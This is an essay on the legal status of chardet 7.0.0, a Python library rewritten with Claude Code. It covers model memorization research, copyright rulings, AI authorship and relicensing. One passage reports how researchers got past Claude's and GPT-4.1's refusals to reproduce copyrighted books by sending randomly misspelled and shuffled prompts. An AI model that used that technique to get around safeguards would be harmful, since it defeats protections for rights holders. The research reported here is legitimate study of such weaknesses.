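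Meeker points out that nobody can fully insulate programmers from public code, and that Blanchard's knowledge of chardet "could not be cleansed". Meeker suggests that AI can help by putting a "neutral actor" between the developer who writes the specification and the developer who writes the new code. The idea has some merit, because when Blanchard asked for a function, Claude chose the names, the order of the steps and the error handling unless he specified them. His old habits could influence those choices only through what he wrote to Claude and what he accepted in review.

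Meeker's arrangement has two developers, however, and the chardet rewrite had only one, who handled both the AI's input and its output. The arrangement also needs an implementer who does not know the old code, but Claude knew the old design from its training and had opened several of the old files. Claude's lack of a personal stake in the license does not make up for that knowledge. Pilgrim was right that adding a code generator did not turn the rewrite into a clean-room implementation.

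## A model trained on the old code

Anthropic very probably trained Claude on chardet's source code, so keeping the old files out of Blanchard's sessions would not have removed any code Claude had memorized. Tests on an earlier Claude model and on other models show that memorization can be extensive. But this matters to chardet's license only if Claude carried memorized, protected code into version 7.0.0, and nobody has shown that it did.

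### What Claude recalled about chardet

Blanchard states that Claude's training data included chardet. To test the model's recall, he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the library's architecture in as much detail as possible, without web searches or external commands. He then checked the answer against version 5.2.0, the latest release available when Anthropic trained the model.

Claude described the probers, the check for byte order marks and the frequency analysis. It explained that each state machine uses two tables, one that sorts the 256 possible bytes into classes and one that gives the next state for each class. It also traced the bytes 0xC4 0xE3, which are valid in GB2312 but not in UTF-8, through the machines for those two encodings and for Shift_JIS, a Japanese encoding. In Shift_JIS, 0xC4 is a complete character and 0xE3 is the start of another, so the detector has to use the frequency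 tables to choose between Shift_JIS and GB2312.

Claude also made mistakes. It got the class hierarchy of the probers wrong, left out the probers for MacRoman, CP949 and Johab, and gave the wrong formula for UTF-8 confidence. The old code names three states (START, ERROR and ITS_ME) and uses bare numbers for the states in between. Claude called those ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE, sensible names that appear nowhere in the source.

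Blanchard concludes that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but did not have a reliable copy of the code. The test supports the first claim but provides little evidence for the second, because he asked for a description rather than code. A model can describe a file badly and still continue it word for word when given the opening lines.

A good description also doesn't prove that Claude memorized any code, because chardet's documentation and the Mozilla research paper behind the original detector explain much of the design. The invented names suggest that Claude was reconstructing the state machines at least partly from a general understanding, since a model reciting the source would have produced the numbers.

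The recall test shows that Claude could have rebuilt something like the old system of probers without opening a file, but Blanchard says version 7.0.0 has no such system.

### How researchers measure memorization

Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorization from extraction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). A model has memorized a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is the narrower case of getting the model to generate the passage. Successful extraction is therefore evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out.

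Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a model 50 tokens of text from its training data and checking whether it generates the next 50 exactly. (Tokens here are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, not JPlag's labels for pieces of code.) An exact match of 50 tokens, or about 38 English words, is very unlikely unless the model has memorized the passage.

A chatbot normally picks each token at random, favoring the likelier ones, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A newer version of the test therefore calculates the probability of an exact match. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p_i$ at each step, the probability of the whole continuation is

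$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

With every $p_i$ at 0.99, the model produces the passage about 61 percent of the time, but with every $p_i$ at 0.9, it does so only about 0.5 percent of the time. If the chance per try is $p$, the chance of producing the passage at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. A passage with a 1 percent chance per try therefore has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries. This makes one answer from Claude, such as the one Blanchard checked, a weak test of what it has memorized.

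### Whole books from Claude and other models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model only the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more.

Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent random variations of the instruction, with changed letters and shuffled words, until one worked. To score the result, they looked for runs of matching words and joined runs separated by small gaps. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, then divided the total by the length of the book.

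| Model | Variations needed | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Claude also produced nearly all of another copyrighted book and two public-domain books. These results were not typical. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily, and most of their attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

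This result matters for chardet because it shows that a Claude model could hold a whole work almost word for word. The percentages don't apply directly, since Claude Opus 4.6 is a later model and chardet is a Python library, not a famous novel. But Blanchard's claim that a model "can't reliably reconstruct exact code" from its training data is too strong if he means it for every file.

### Functions that come back in different code

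Code is harder to test for copying than prose because so much of it is predictable. A model may write the same ten lines as an existing program because most programmers would write them that way.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing pairs of closely related models. The target model had trained on a particular set of code, and the reference model was an earlier or more general version without that training. If only the target reproduced a function, memorization was the more likely explanation. The paper tested four open models this way, with up to 5,000 functions for each set of training code. Every function was 10 to 50 lines long, and another model had judged that it contained meaningful logic and not just boilerplate.

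The models received each function's first line, which gives its name and parameters, and some of the code before it. In one set of Python code, the target model reproduced 1.6 percent of the functions almost word for word. The reference model did so for 1.2 percent, so most of those matches didn't depend on the extra training. Across all the sets, the target model reproduced between 0.3 and 1.0 percent of functions almost word for word when the reference model did not.

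The researchers also looked for functions that did the same thing with different code. A coding agent wrote ten inputs for each function and ran the original and the model's version on all of them. The two counted as equivalent if they behaved identically on at least 80 percent of the inputs. By this measure, the target model alone reproduced another 0.3 to 3.4 percent of functions in code that a text comparison did not flag. For the largest model, text comparison missed 92 percent of the functions that the agent caught.

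In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model reproduced its logic with a completely different structure, while the reference model produced something unrelated.

Meeus and colleagues treat this as a leak of the original author's logic, which it would be for a company with secret algorithms. It matters less under copyright law, which leaves anyone free to copy behavior and methods. The example of the cities is closer to what copyright protects, because a choice of values can be original. The nearest equivalents in chardet are its tables, such as the map of related encodings, and JPlag missed that map.

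These percentages are averages over thousands of functions, and chardet is probably not average. The models in the study were more likely to reproduce code that occurred many times in their training data. Python functions that the largest model reproduced nearly verbatim had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce in either way. Because duplication matters so much, *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a study of Java code, drew its samples of original training data only from code that occurred more than three times. For years, the installer pip and the popular library requests both shipped with their own copies of chardet, so there are many copies of its files.

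The study's target models had trained on more than the functions in question, so some of the apparent memorization may be greater coding skill. All four models are also open models, probably much smaller than Claude. Within one family, the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced the behavior of 20 to 70 percent more functions than the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a larger model would retain more.

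A researcher could run a similar experiment on chardet by giving Opus 4.6 the opening lines of functions from version 5.2.0 and of functions written for 6.0.0, then comparing how often it reproduces the rest. The newer functions would serve as a control because 6.0.0 came out after Anthropic had trained the model. A much higher rate for the older functions would suggest memorization, but it would not show that any of their code reached version 7.0.0.

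### Whether instructions not to copy work

The evidence supports Blanchard's view that telling Claude not to use LGPL code made copying less likely but could not rule it out. In 2024, Aerni and colleagues measured how much of chatbots' ordinary answers already existed on the internet. They found that suitable prompts reduced the overlap on average but did not prevent the worst cases.

An instruction changes which tokens a model is likely to produce next, but the model has no index linking the lines it generates to the files where they first appeared. If asked to, Claude could easily avoid reproducing a chardet file, but it would have more trouble noticing that a helper function it was writing for another purpose matched one from an LGPL project.

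Developers' safeguards are not complete protection either. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, but Ahmed and colleagues got around the refusals with misspelled instructions. Nobody accuses Blanchard of deliberately doing anything like this. Meeus and colleagues tried to suppress memorized functions with further training. Their best method rewarded the model for writing equivalent code in a different form, but even this method made the model somewhat worse at programming.

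Blanchard's instruction is therefore weak evidence about what the new code contains.

### Training, the model and its output

People who object that Claude trained on chardet may be making any of three legal claims:

- Anthropic infringed copyright when it copied chardet to train Claude.
- Claude itself contains a copy of chardet.
- A particular piece of Claude's output, such as a function in version 7.0.0, copies protected expression from chardet.

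Only the claim about output can determine chardet's license, because a court would look for protected expression in the files Blanchard released, not in Claude itself. If Anthropic broke the law by training on chardet, the copyright holders could sue Anthropic, but a ruling in their favor would not make everything Claude writes a derivative work of chardet. Otherwise, every program written with Claude would be a derivative work of every project in the training data, and no license could satisfy the terms of all those projects.

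Training still matters to the claim about output because it can provide access to the original code. Suppose a programmer who has never heard of chardet asks Claude for an encoding detector and receives one of Pilgrim's functions, nearly word for word. The programmer did not knowingly copy anything, but the function was not created independently. Infringement does not require intent, so a claim of independent creation would probably fail. No US court is known to have decided whether a model's training counts as access by its user, but a court seems unlikely to ignore the connection when the match is that close.

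Claude's training on the old code adds little on this point, since Blanchard admits that he knew the code himself. But because of that training, he cannot argue that a suspicious match must be a coincidence just because Claude wrote the line. Corbet is right that the training data "muddies the picture," because it makes copying more plausible.

### Rulings on training

The Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, shows how separate a model's training and output can be. Ross built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. For its training, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

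Ross's product showed users only passages from court opinions, which have no copyright, but Ross still infringed by copying headnotes to build it. The judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross used them for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Its reach is uncertain. The judges called it an ordinary copyright case and noted that Ross's system did not generate new text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in pending AI cases.

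The trial judge's method for identifying copying in Ross is also useful for chardet. A headnote and a memo question could resemble each other because both followed the same court opinion. The judge therefore compared all three texts and found 2,243 headnotes where the question closely matched the headnote but differed from the opinion. An expert could similarly compare chardet's old and new maps of related encodings with the web standard that the old map credits. Entries that appear in both maps but not in the standard would be possible evidence of copying. The court in Ross was examining training materials, but the same comparison applies equally to output.

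A trial court had ruled more favorably for AI developers in Bartz v. Anthropic. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because the purpose was highly transformative. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. But he did not excuse the millions of pirated copies that Anthropic had collected for a permanent library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over them.

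Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books. This did not change the result, partly because the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text. He said the case would have been different if they had been able to show that it did. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in Bartz, and in a similar case against Meta, had no compelling evidence of copied output. Ahmed and colleagues extracted whole books from Claude a few weeks after the Bartz ruling.

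Neither decision settles whether Anthropic could lawfully train on chardet. Anthropic would have a defense that Ross lacked, because the LGPL lets anyone copy the source code, subject to conditions. The answer would not change the legal position of Blanchard's release, because he did not train Claude.

### Whether a model contains a copy

A German ruling gives the most support to the idea that a model contains its training data. GEMA, a society that manages rights for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that both the lyrics in the outputs and the lyrics memorized in the model were infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

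In the GEMA decision, the court inferred that the lyrics were in the model because they were so easy to extract. Nobody has published a comparable result for chardet's code. Blanchard's recall test would not be enough to support the same inference, since Claude's description paraphrased the design and contained errors.

Even a successful extraction would mainly be a problem for Anthropic. If a US court followed the same reasoning, the copyright holders could argue that Claude's weights include an unauthorized copy of the library, but that copy would be on Anthropic's servers. It would not mean that version 7.0.0, which consists of 23 Python files and some statistical models trained on public text, also contains a copy.

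### The Copilot case

The lawsuit closest to chardet's subject, the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), is about open source code, but the appeal concerned a narrower question than infringement. A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools trained on public code from GitHub. They alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code without the author's name, copyright notice or license. Their complaint included examples they described as "essentially verbatim."

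Their claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing or altering such information. On 16 September the judges upheld its dismissal. They accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but held that Copilot generates a new work that never had the notice, rather than stripping the notice from an existing copy.

Calling Copilot's output "new works" does not rule out copyright infringement. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that a "similar or derivative work" without the notice does not violate section 1202(b) unless someone removed or altered the notice. They evidently thought that output could be a derivative work and still comply with that section. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting the defendants, acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability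 for copyright infringement. Its headline, which says that the court "saves AI training," overstates the ruling.

The judges did not decide whether Copilot's output infringed copyright or whether training on open source code is fair use, because the programmers' complaint no longer had a claim for ordinary copyright infringement by the time of the appeal. They also refused to consider an argument about what the companies had done with the code they fed into the models. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The appeal did not include two claims for breach of contract, one of which concerns the open source licenses.

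Under the ruling, a chardet copyright holder could not win a section 1202(b) claim merely by showing that version 7.0.0 resembles the old library and lacks the LGPL notice. The holder would need facts showing that someone removed the notice from a copy. According to CCIA, the judges accepted that similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal, so comparing the two programs is again the important step.

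### Kooyman and Perens on the risk

Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation, argues that there is nothing "clean" about a language model that has ingested the code it is supposed to reimplement. This accurately describes the process, since Claude had learned chardet well enough to explain its state machines byte by byte.

Kooyman's argument, like Pilgrim's objection about exposure, does not establish that the LGPL covers the result. It is stronger as a warning about evidence. A developer who relies on a model loses the simplest defense to a suspicious match, and showing that no old file was open at the time does not restore it.

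Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, considers the resulting program more important than how it was written. In a comment that Blanchard quotes, Perens says that if someone has verified that an AI-written open source program has low similarity to other works, he does not currently recommend rejecting it over legal risk. He compares AI to "a blender that mixes something close to the sum of human knowledge," and says the result can't be recognized as derived from any one source.

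Perens's view is closer to how a US court would approach the question, but his blender analogy doesn't fit works that a model has memorized. Anyone could recognize the source of a nearly complete *Harry Potter*. His recommendation avoids this problem by requiring a check, so its reliability depends on the check. The tools Blanchard used would probably miss a function that Claude had rebuilt from memory in a different form.

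His condition also refers to similarity to "other works." Blanchard compared the architecture of version 7.0.0 with those of other detectors, but he ran the similarity tools only on releases of chardet. Claude presumably also trained on other encoding detectors, some under licenses with their own conditions. The published scores do not show whether it reproduced code from those detectors.

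## Whether code written by Claude can be copyrighted and licensed

Blanchard probably owns no copyright in most of version 7.0.0, because US law requires a human author and Claude wrote nearly all of the code. He therefore had little to license under MIT, and he dealt with this problem three weeks later by switching to 0BSD.

### The human authorship rule

The leading case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, is about a picture. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", which his program, the Creativity Machine, had generated. He named the program as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human being to author the work "in the first instance".

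The judges found this requirement in the text of the Act, because several of its provisions make sense only if the author is a person. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. An application for registration must give the author's nationality or domicile.

Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output to which no person made a direct, traditional contribution as an author. On 2 March 2026, the day Blanchard released version 7.0.0, the Court declined to hear the case. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court gave no reasons. The refusal leaves the lower court's decision standing but is not a ruling on the merits. *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*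 (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship in another case.

Thaler claimed no creative role in the picture, so the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), they expressly left that question open. That question is the one that matters for chardet, because Blanchard never named Claude as the author and did a good deal of work himself.

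### Prompts, source material and editing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest guidance on human contributions. It concludes that copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material. Using AI as an assistant, for example to find errors in code, does not reduce a person's own copyright. In cases between these two, protection depends on what the person contributed.

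The Office considers prompts alone insufficient for copyright because they convey ideas, while the system determines how those ideas are expressed. As an example, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, or mention the human hand that held the newspaper in the result. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling dice again. It also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that someone becomes the author of an output by accepting it.

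The most useful precedent for software is S.O.S. v. Payday (1989). A company's representative had told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but had written none of the code. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author, and compared the supplier of an idea to "the supplier of the disk on which the program is stored".

Someone can still be an author without doing the typing. In Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce (1991), a man had a printer combine a set of maps and directed the work in detail. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author because the printer had only transcribed his expression. A programmer who dictated a function to Claude line by line would have a similar claim.

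People can also claim copyright in their own work when it remains visible in an AI's output. One artist drew a mask surrounded by roses and had an image generator turn it into a realistic picture. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that survived, but not the lighting and three-dimensional features that the AI had added. But it refused to register an image that Ankit Sahni made by having software render his photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Sahni sued in May 2026.

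Editing AI output can also create copyright. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Copyright Office's statement that a person may modify AI output "to such a degree that the modifications meet the standard for copyright protection". Creative arrangement can qualify too, but the protection is narrower. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* includes a book that Elisa Shupe produced with ChatGPT. Shupe's lawyer argued that she had adjusted almost every line, but her registration covers the selection and arrangement of the text, not the individual sentences.

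Courts do not have to adopt the Office's view of the law, and some specialists disagree with it. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person whose instructions are detailed enough should count as the author of the output. The Office accepts that it might reach a different conclusion if later systems give users more control.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

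The first ruling on how much direction is enough for copyright will probably come from a federal court in Colorado. Jason Allen won a state art competition with an image he made using the image generator Midjourney. He says he entered at least 624 prompts, then edited the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register Allen's own contributions if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He declined, and sued after the Office refused to register the whole image.

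Allen argues that the U.S. Copyright Office applies a double standard, since photographers can own copyright in pictures that depend heavily on luck. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office replies that randomness matters because it shows how much of the expression came from Midjourney, not because randomness itself rules out copyright. In one of the Office's examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and almost everything else.

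Both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates, and the court appears not to have ruled since. Even if Allen wins, the ruling might be narrow. He has to show that the Copyright Office acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, so the court could just tell the Office to examine his contribution more closely.

The case also applies imperfectly to coding agents. In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office says the dispute does not concern newer models that let people edit an image step by step. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the next one. Claude Code can revise the files it has already written, so each of Blanchard's requests could build on the last. The comparison with rolling dice therefore fits Blanchard less well than it fits Allen.

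The Office's other argument applies fully to Blanchard. A request to check for a byte order mark first is an idea, and programmers could write many different functions to implement it. If Claude chose among them, Blanchard did not author the function, no matter how many revisions he requested.

### What Blanchard contributed to version 7

Blanchard's requirements give him almost no claim to the code, because they describe goals and functions. He is in much the same position as the representative in S.O.S., except that he is an expert programmer and supervised the work.

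The design documents are more detailed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026), by the lawyer Michael Justus, suggests that human-written specifications may be the most valuable thing a company can protect when AI agents write its code. But copyright in a specification covers its wording and any original expression in its diagrams, not the methods it describes. Copying chardet's code without its design documents would not normally infringe any copyright in those documents. Blanchard also produced his design document with Claude's help, so he may not have written all of it.

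The best argument for copyright based on the design is that Blanchard selected and arranged the twelve stages. Justus says such a claim is possible even when a person has written none of the code, but that the protection is "thin" and may not extend to a standard or obvious architecture. Blanchard's own defense against Pilgrim undermines this argument because it treats the techniques in 7.0.0 as standard and unprotectable. If he is right, he can hardly own the arrangement, though a court might still find something original in the details.

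Blanchard's review of the code adds little to the case that he is its author. Approving a function is the kind of adoption that the Copyright Office rejects as a basis for authorship, and accepting responsibility for the code does not make him its author. Rewriting a function by hand during review could create copyright in the changes, but he does not identify any such changes in 7.0.0.

The best public evidence of who wrote what is chardet's changelog. Blanchard marks entries "via Claude" if he developed them with Claude Code, and says that he wrote his unmarked entries without AI. From 7.0.0 to 7.4.0, which came out on 26 March, there are 38 entries, and 32 of them have the label. One of the 32 is the entire rewrite. Two of the unmarked entries are by other contributors, Alex Rembish and Bruno Verachten. The remaining four are Blanchard's:

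- adding missing names to a table that links encodings to languages
- fixing an error in the handling of UTF-7 under PyPy
- stopping the detector from mistaking some ASCII text with plus signs for UTF-7
- correcting a date in the license file

Nobody could claim copyright in a corrected date, and the missing names probably aren't original enough to be protected either. The two UTF-7 fixes might contain a few lines of protected code, if there was more than one sensible way to write them. Any copyright would cover only those lines, not the rest of the detector.

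These labels are a rough measure because they apply to whole entries, so Blanchard may have typed part of a change marked "via Claude". Even the switch to 0BSD has the label, although the decision was obviously his. But Blanchard had no reason to understate his share of the writing, and a court would probably take the labels seriously. The session transcripts could show his contribution in much more detail.

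Blanchard's strongest claim may be to material he brought over from the old library. The map of languages to encodings and the era classifications came from his own earlier work, much as the roses in the registered picture came from the artist's drawing. The changelog supports this, since the only version 6.0.0 entry labeled "via Claude" is for a command-line option, and the entries for the 38 new languages and the era system are unmarked. So the parts of 7.0.0 that Blanchard most plausibly owns are among those Claude took from the LGPL version.

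If Blanchard applied to register 7.0.0, he would have to exclude the AI-generated code. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Copyright Office allows registration of computer programs* (2025) reports that the Office was registering programs on that basis in early 2025. Justus says applicants can exclude "source code generated by artificial intelligence" without listing the lines. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works of all kinds made using AI. A certificate with such an exclusion doesn't establish who wrote a particular function, and no US court is known to have decided that question for an AI-written program.

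### From MIT to 0BSD

Someone who removes the notice from MIT-licensed code normally loses permission to copy it and infringes the copyright. But if a file has no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy it, so a company could put it in a closed product and delete Blanchard's name without infringing. He could try suing for breach of contract, but he would have to show that the company had agreed to the license, which is difficult when it was already free to copy the file.

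The license would still apply to anything a person wrote. Someone who copied the whole package would also copy Blanchard's tables and the handwritten fixes, so a cautious company would have kept the notice anyway. Keeping it takes almost no effort, and the alternative is to work out which lines a person wrote.

Fontana raised this problem on 19 March in Beasley's Fedora discussion. He called it "possibly questionable" to put the MIT license on code that was apparently almost all AI-generated, if such code has no copyright. The objection is that the license claims too much, because its conditions imply that someone owns the code and can enforce them.

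Blanchard moved the project to 0BSD five days later, which Fontana describes as a response to this issue. Blanchard says in a footnote to his post that 0BSD is equivalent to the public domain and "sidesteps the question of whether AI-generated code is copyrightable". This is a fair description, because anyone can use the code without conditions whether Blanchard owns part of it and licenses that part under 0BSD or owns none of it. The license also helps in countries where the code might have copyright even though it has none in the United States.

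A copyright holder can drop conditions on his own work, but Rembish's fix was added in version 7.0.1, when the project was under MIT. If Rembish wrote it himself and it is original enough for copyright, Blanchard needed his consent to remove the notice requirement from it. The fix may well be too small to matter, but the rule that made relicensing the old chardet so difficult also applies to the new one once other people contribute protected code.

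### Code without copyright can still infringe

Even if nobody owns the copyright in AI-written code, the code may contain parts of an older work whose copyright owner can object to its use. Similarly, someone who photocopies a recent novel has no copyright in the photocopy, but the novelist still has copyright in the novel.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for an encoding detector and gets 200 lines of code. Of these, 160 are new and 40 closely match a protected function that Pilgrim wrote for chardet. The programmer releases all 200 lines under 0BSD, and a company builds them into a closed-source product.

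The programmer has no copyright in the 160 new lines, because no person wrote them. Anyone may copy those lines, with or without the license. Pilgrim still owns the copyright in the other 40, and the programmer had no right to release them under 0BSD. The company has no valid permission to use them, even if it relied on the license in good faith. Pilgrim could sue the company unless it has another defense, such as fair use. The company would have to remove the 40 lines or comply with the LGPL.

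Neither the authorship rule nor the switch to 0BSD therefore answers Pilgrim's objection to chardet 7.0.0.

### What Anthropic's terms can transfer

Under the commercial terms Anthropic introduced in January 2024, the customer owns Claude's output, and Anthropic assigns to the customer any rights it may have in it. Its consumer terms contain a similar assignment. Both assignments cover only whatever rights exist, because a contract cannot create a copyright.

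A human programmer hired to write the code would have been its author and could have signed the copyright over to Blanchard. But Claude cannot be an author, and Anthropic did not write the code, so neither had a copyright to give him. Blanchard also cannot treat Claude as an employee whose work belongs to its employer. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects that theory because an AI system is not an author and cannot enter into a binding contract. Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid* reports that the government took the same position against Thaler, and warns companies that contracts cannot make a machine an author.

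The terms are still useful to Blanchard because they prevent Anthropic from claiming the code. They don't affect third parties who copy it, since those people never agreed to the terms.

In its 2024 commercial terms, Anthropic also offered an indemnity, promising to defend customers against claims that Claude's output infringes someone else's copyright. The promise excluded claims arising from material the customer had supplied, and uses the customer knew or should have known were infringing. Blanchard knew the old license and directed Claude to several old files, so Anthropic might have grounds to refuse if the claim concerned material from those files. He does not say which terms applied to his account, and the consumer terms offered no such protection. In any case, the promise covered only Anthropic's customers, not everyone who installs a library that a customer released.

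### Why copyleft projects have more to lose

A copyleft license relies on copyright to make people share their changes. Suppose a GPL program has ten modules, and Claude wrote one of them without any creative contribution from a person. A company could copy only that module into a closed product without permission, so it wouldn't have to accept the GPL. If it copied the whole program, it would have to follow the license because people wrote the other modules.

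It would also be harder for the project to sue, because it would have to show that the company copied something a person wrote. Justus recommends recording human contributions as the work happens, with notes, tags on commits and even records of rejected suggestions. Some tools are supposed to track human and AI code line by line, but he notes that their results are untested in court. A copyleft project that uses coding agents heavily therefore needs better records than most projects keep.

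A permissive project has much less to lose. Under MIT, it could lose the right to insist on credit for the AI-written parts, while under 0BSD it would lose nothing. This may explain why Blanchard could resolve the problem so easily. He wanted people to use chardet freely, and they can do that just as well if the code has no copyright.

The authorship rule therefore makes AI rewrites more useful for removing copyleft than for adding it. If a rewrite contains no protected expression from an LGPL program, the developer can release the rewrite without conditions. But if a developer uses Claude to rewrite an MIT-licensed program and releases the result under the LGPL, they would have trouble enforcing that license over the parts Claude wrote.

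Code that people add to an AI-written program can still be protected by copyright. A person or company could write a new module for chardet 7 and either release it under the LGPL or keep it closed. Fontana suggests that projects like this should have an easy way to state which license they want for later human contributions. Such a statement would not give the existing code a copyright.

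## Who owns the old code and who could enforce its license

Pilgrim, chardet's original author, objected to the rewrite, but he owns only part of the old code. Much of the old design came from Mozilla's detector. If a court found that design in version 7.0.0, the right to sue over it would belong mainly to whoever now holds the copyright in Mozilla's code. Pilgrim could sue only over protected material he added.

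### The owners of the old releases

The copyright file that Debian keeps for chardet gives a name and dates for each owner it knows of. Combined with the project's history, it gives this chain:

| Copyright holder | Years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape | 1998, 2001, 2005 | Original detector in C++ |
| Mozilla Foundation | 2003 | Work on the same detector |
| Mark Pilgrim | 2006–2008 | Translation into Python |
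| Erik Rose | 2012 | Command-line tool |
| Ian Cordasco | 2012–2013 | charade, the copy for Python 3 |
| Dan Blanchard | 2013–2022 | Later maintenance |

The list omits David Cramer and Toshio Kuratomi, who also contributed to the 2012 releases. They don't need to be listed to hold copyright, because US law has not required a copyright notice since 1989. Contributors own the protected code they wrote, unless they signed it over or wrote it for an employer.

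Some of these owners would be hard to find. AOL bought Netscape in 1999, and anyone relying on Netscape's copyright would have to trace who holds it now. Individual authors' copyrights last 70 years after their deaths, and Meeker warns that they will pass to heirs who may be indifferent or hostile to open source.

The LGPL may not have been the only license on the original detector. Debian lists uchardet, a C++ detector with the same Netscape copyright dates, under the user's choice of the Mozilla Public License (MPL) 1.1, the GPL or the LGPL. The MPL is also copyleft, but it applies file by file. If only Netscape's expression had survived in version 7.0.0, Blanchard might be able to put the affected files under the MPL without changing the license on the others, but he still could not put the affected files under MIT or 0BSD.

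### Why line counts are rough evidence

Of the 7,188 lines that Blanchard counts as Pilgrim's, charade 1.0.0 still had 2,999. The number had fallen to 1,282 by the time of chardet 3.0.0 and to 1,207 by version 6.0.0. If all 1,207 were in handwritten files, they made up about 11 percent of the handwritten code in 6.0.0.

The counts can be wrong in either direction. Blanchard points out that plain git blame does not follow code from one file to another, so it may credit Pilgrim with too little. But it also credits him with every line of version 1.0, which was a translation of other people's work, and counts a row of numbers in a frequency table the same as a line of original code.

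Under section 103(b) of the Copyright Act, the copyright in a derivative work "extends only to the material contributed by the author of such work" and gives no rights in the older material. Suppose Netscape wrote a function in C++, and Pilgrim translated it into 40 lines of Python and added 10 lines of his own. Blanchard later renamed a variable that occurs in 30 of the 50 lines. Git blame would attribute 30 lines to Blanchard and 20 to Pilgrim. But Blanchard would probably own nothing in the function, because renaming a variable is not original enough. Pilgrim would own his 10 lines and any creative choices he made in translating the rest. The remaining expression would belong to the owner of Netscape's copyright.

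Blanchard traces several features of the old `universaldetector.py` to Mozilla, including how it passes text to the probers and compares their confidence scores. This weakens Pilgrim's position on architecture, because if copyright protects those features, he owns at most what he changed in them.

### Whether Blanchard may relicense his own files

Blanchard writes that he owns the code in `charsets.py`, `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` and "can license it however I want". He is right in principle, because an author who releases code under the LGPL keeps the copyright and may offer the same code on other terms. Anyone who already received the code under the LGPL keeps the permission to use it under that license.

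The commit history supports his claim to these three files, but it would not show whether he had adapted a passage from older code, so section 103(b) could still limit what he owns.

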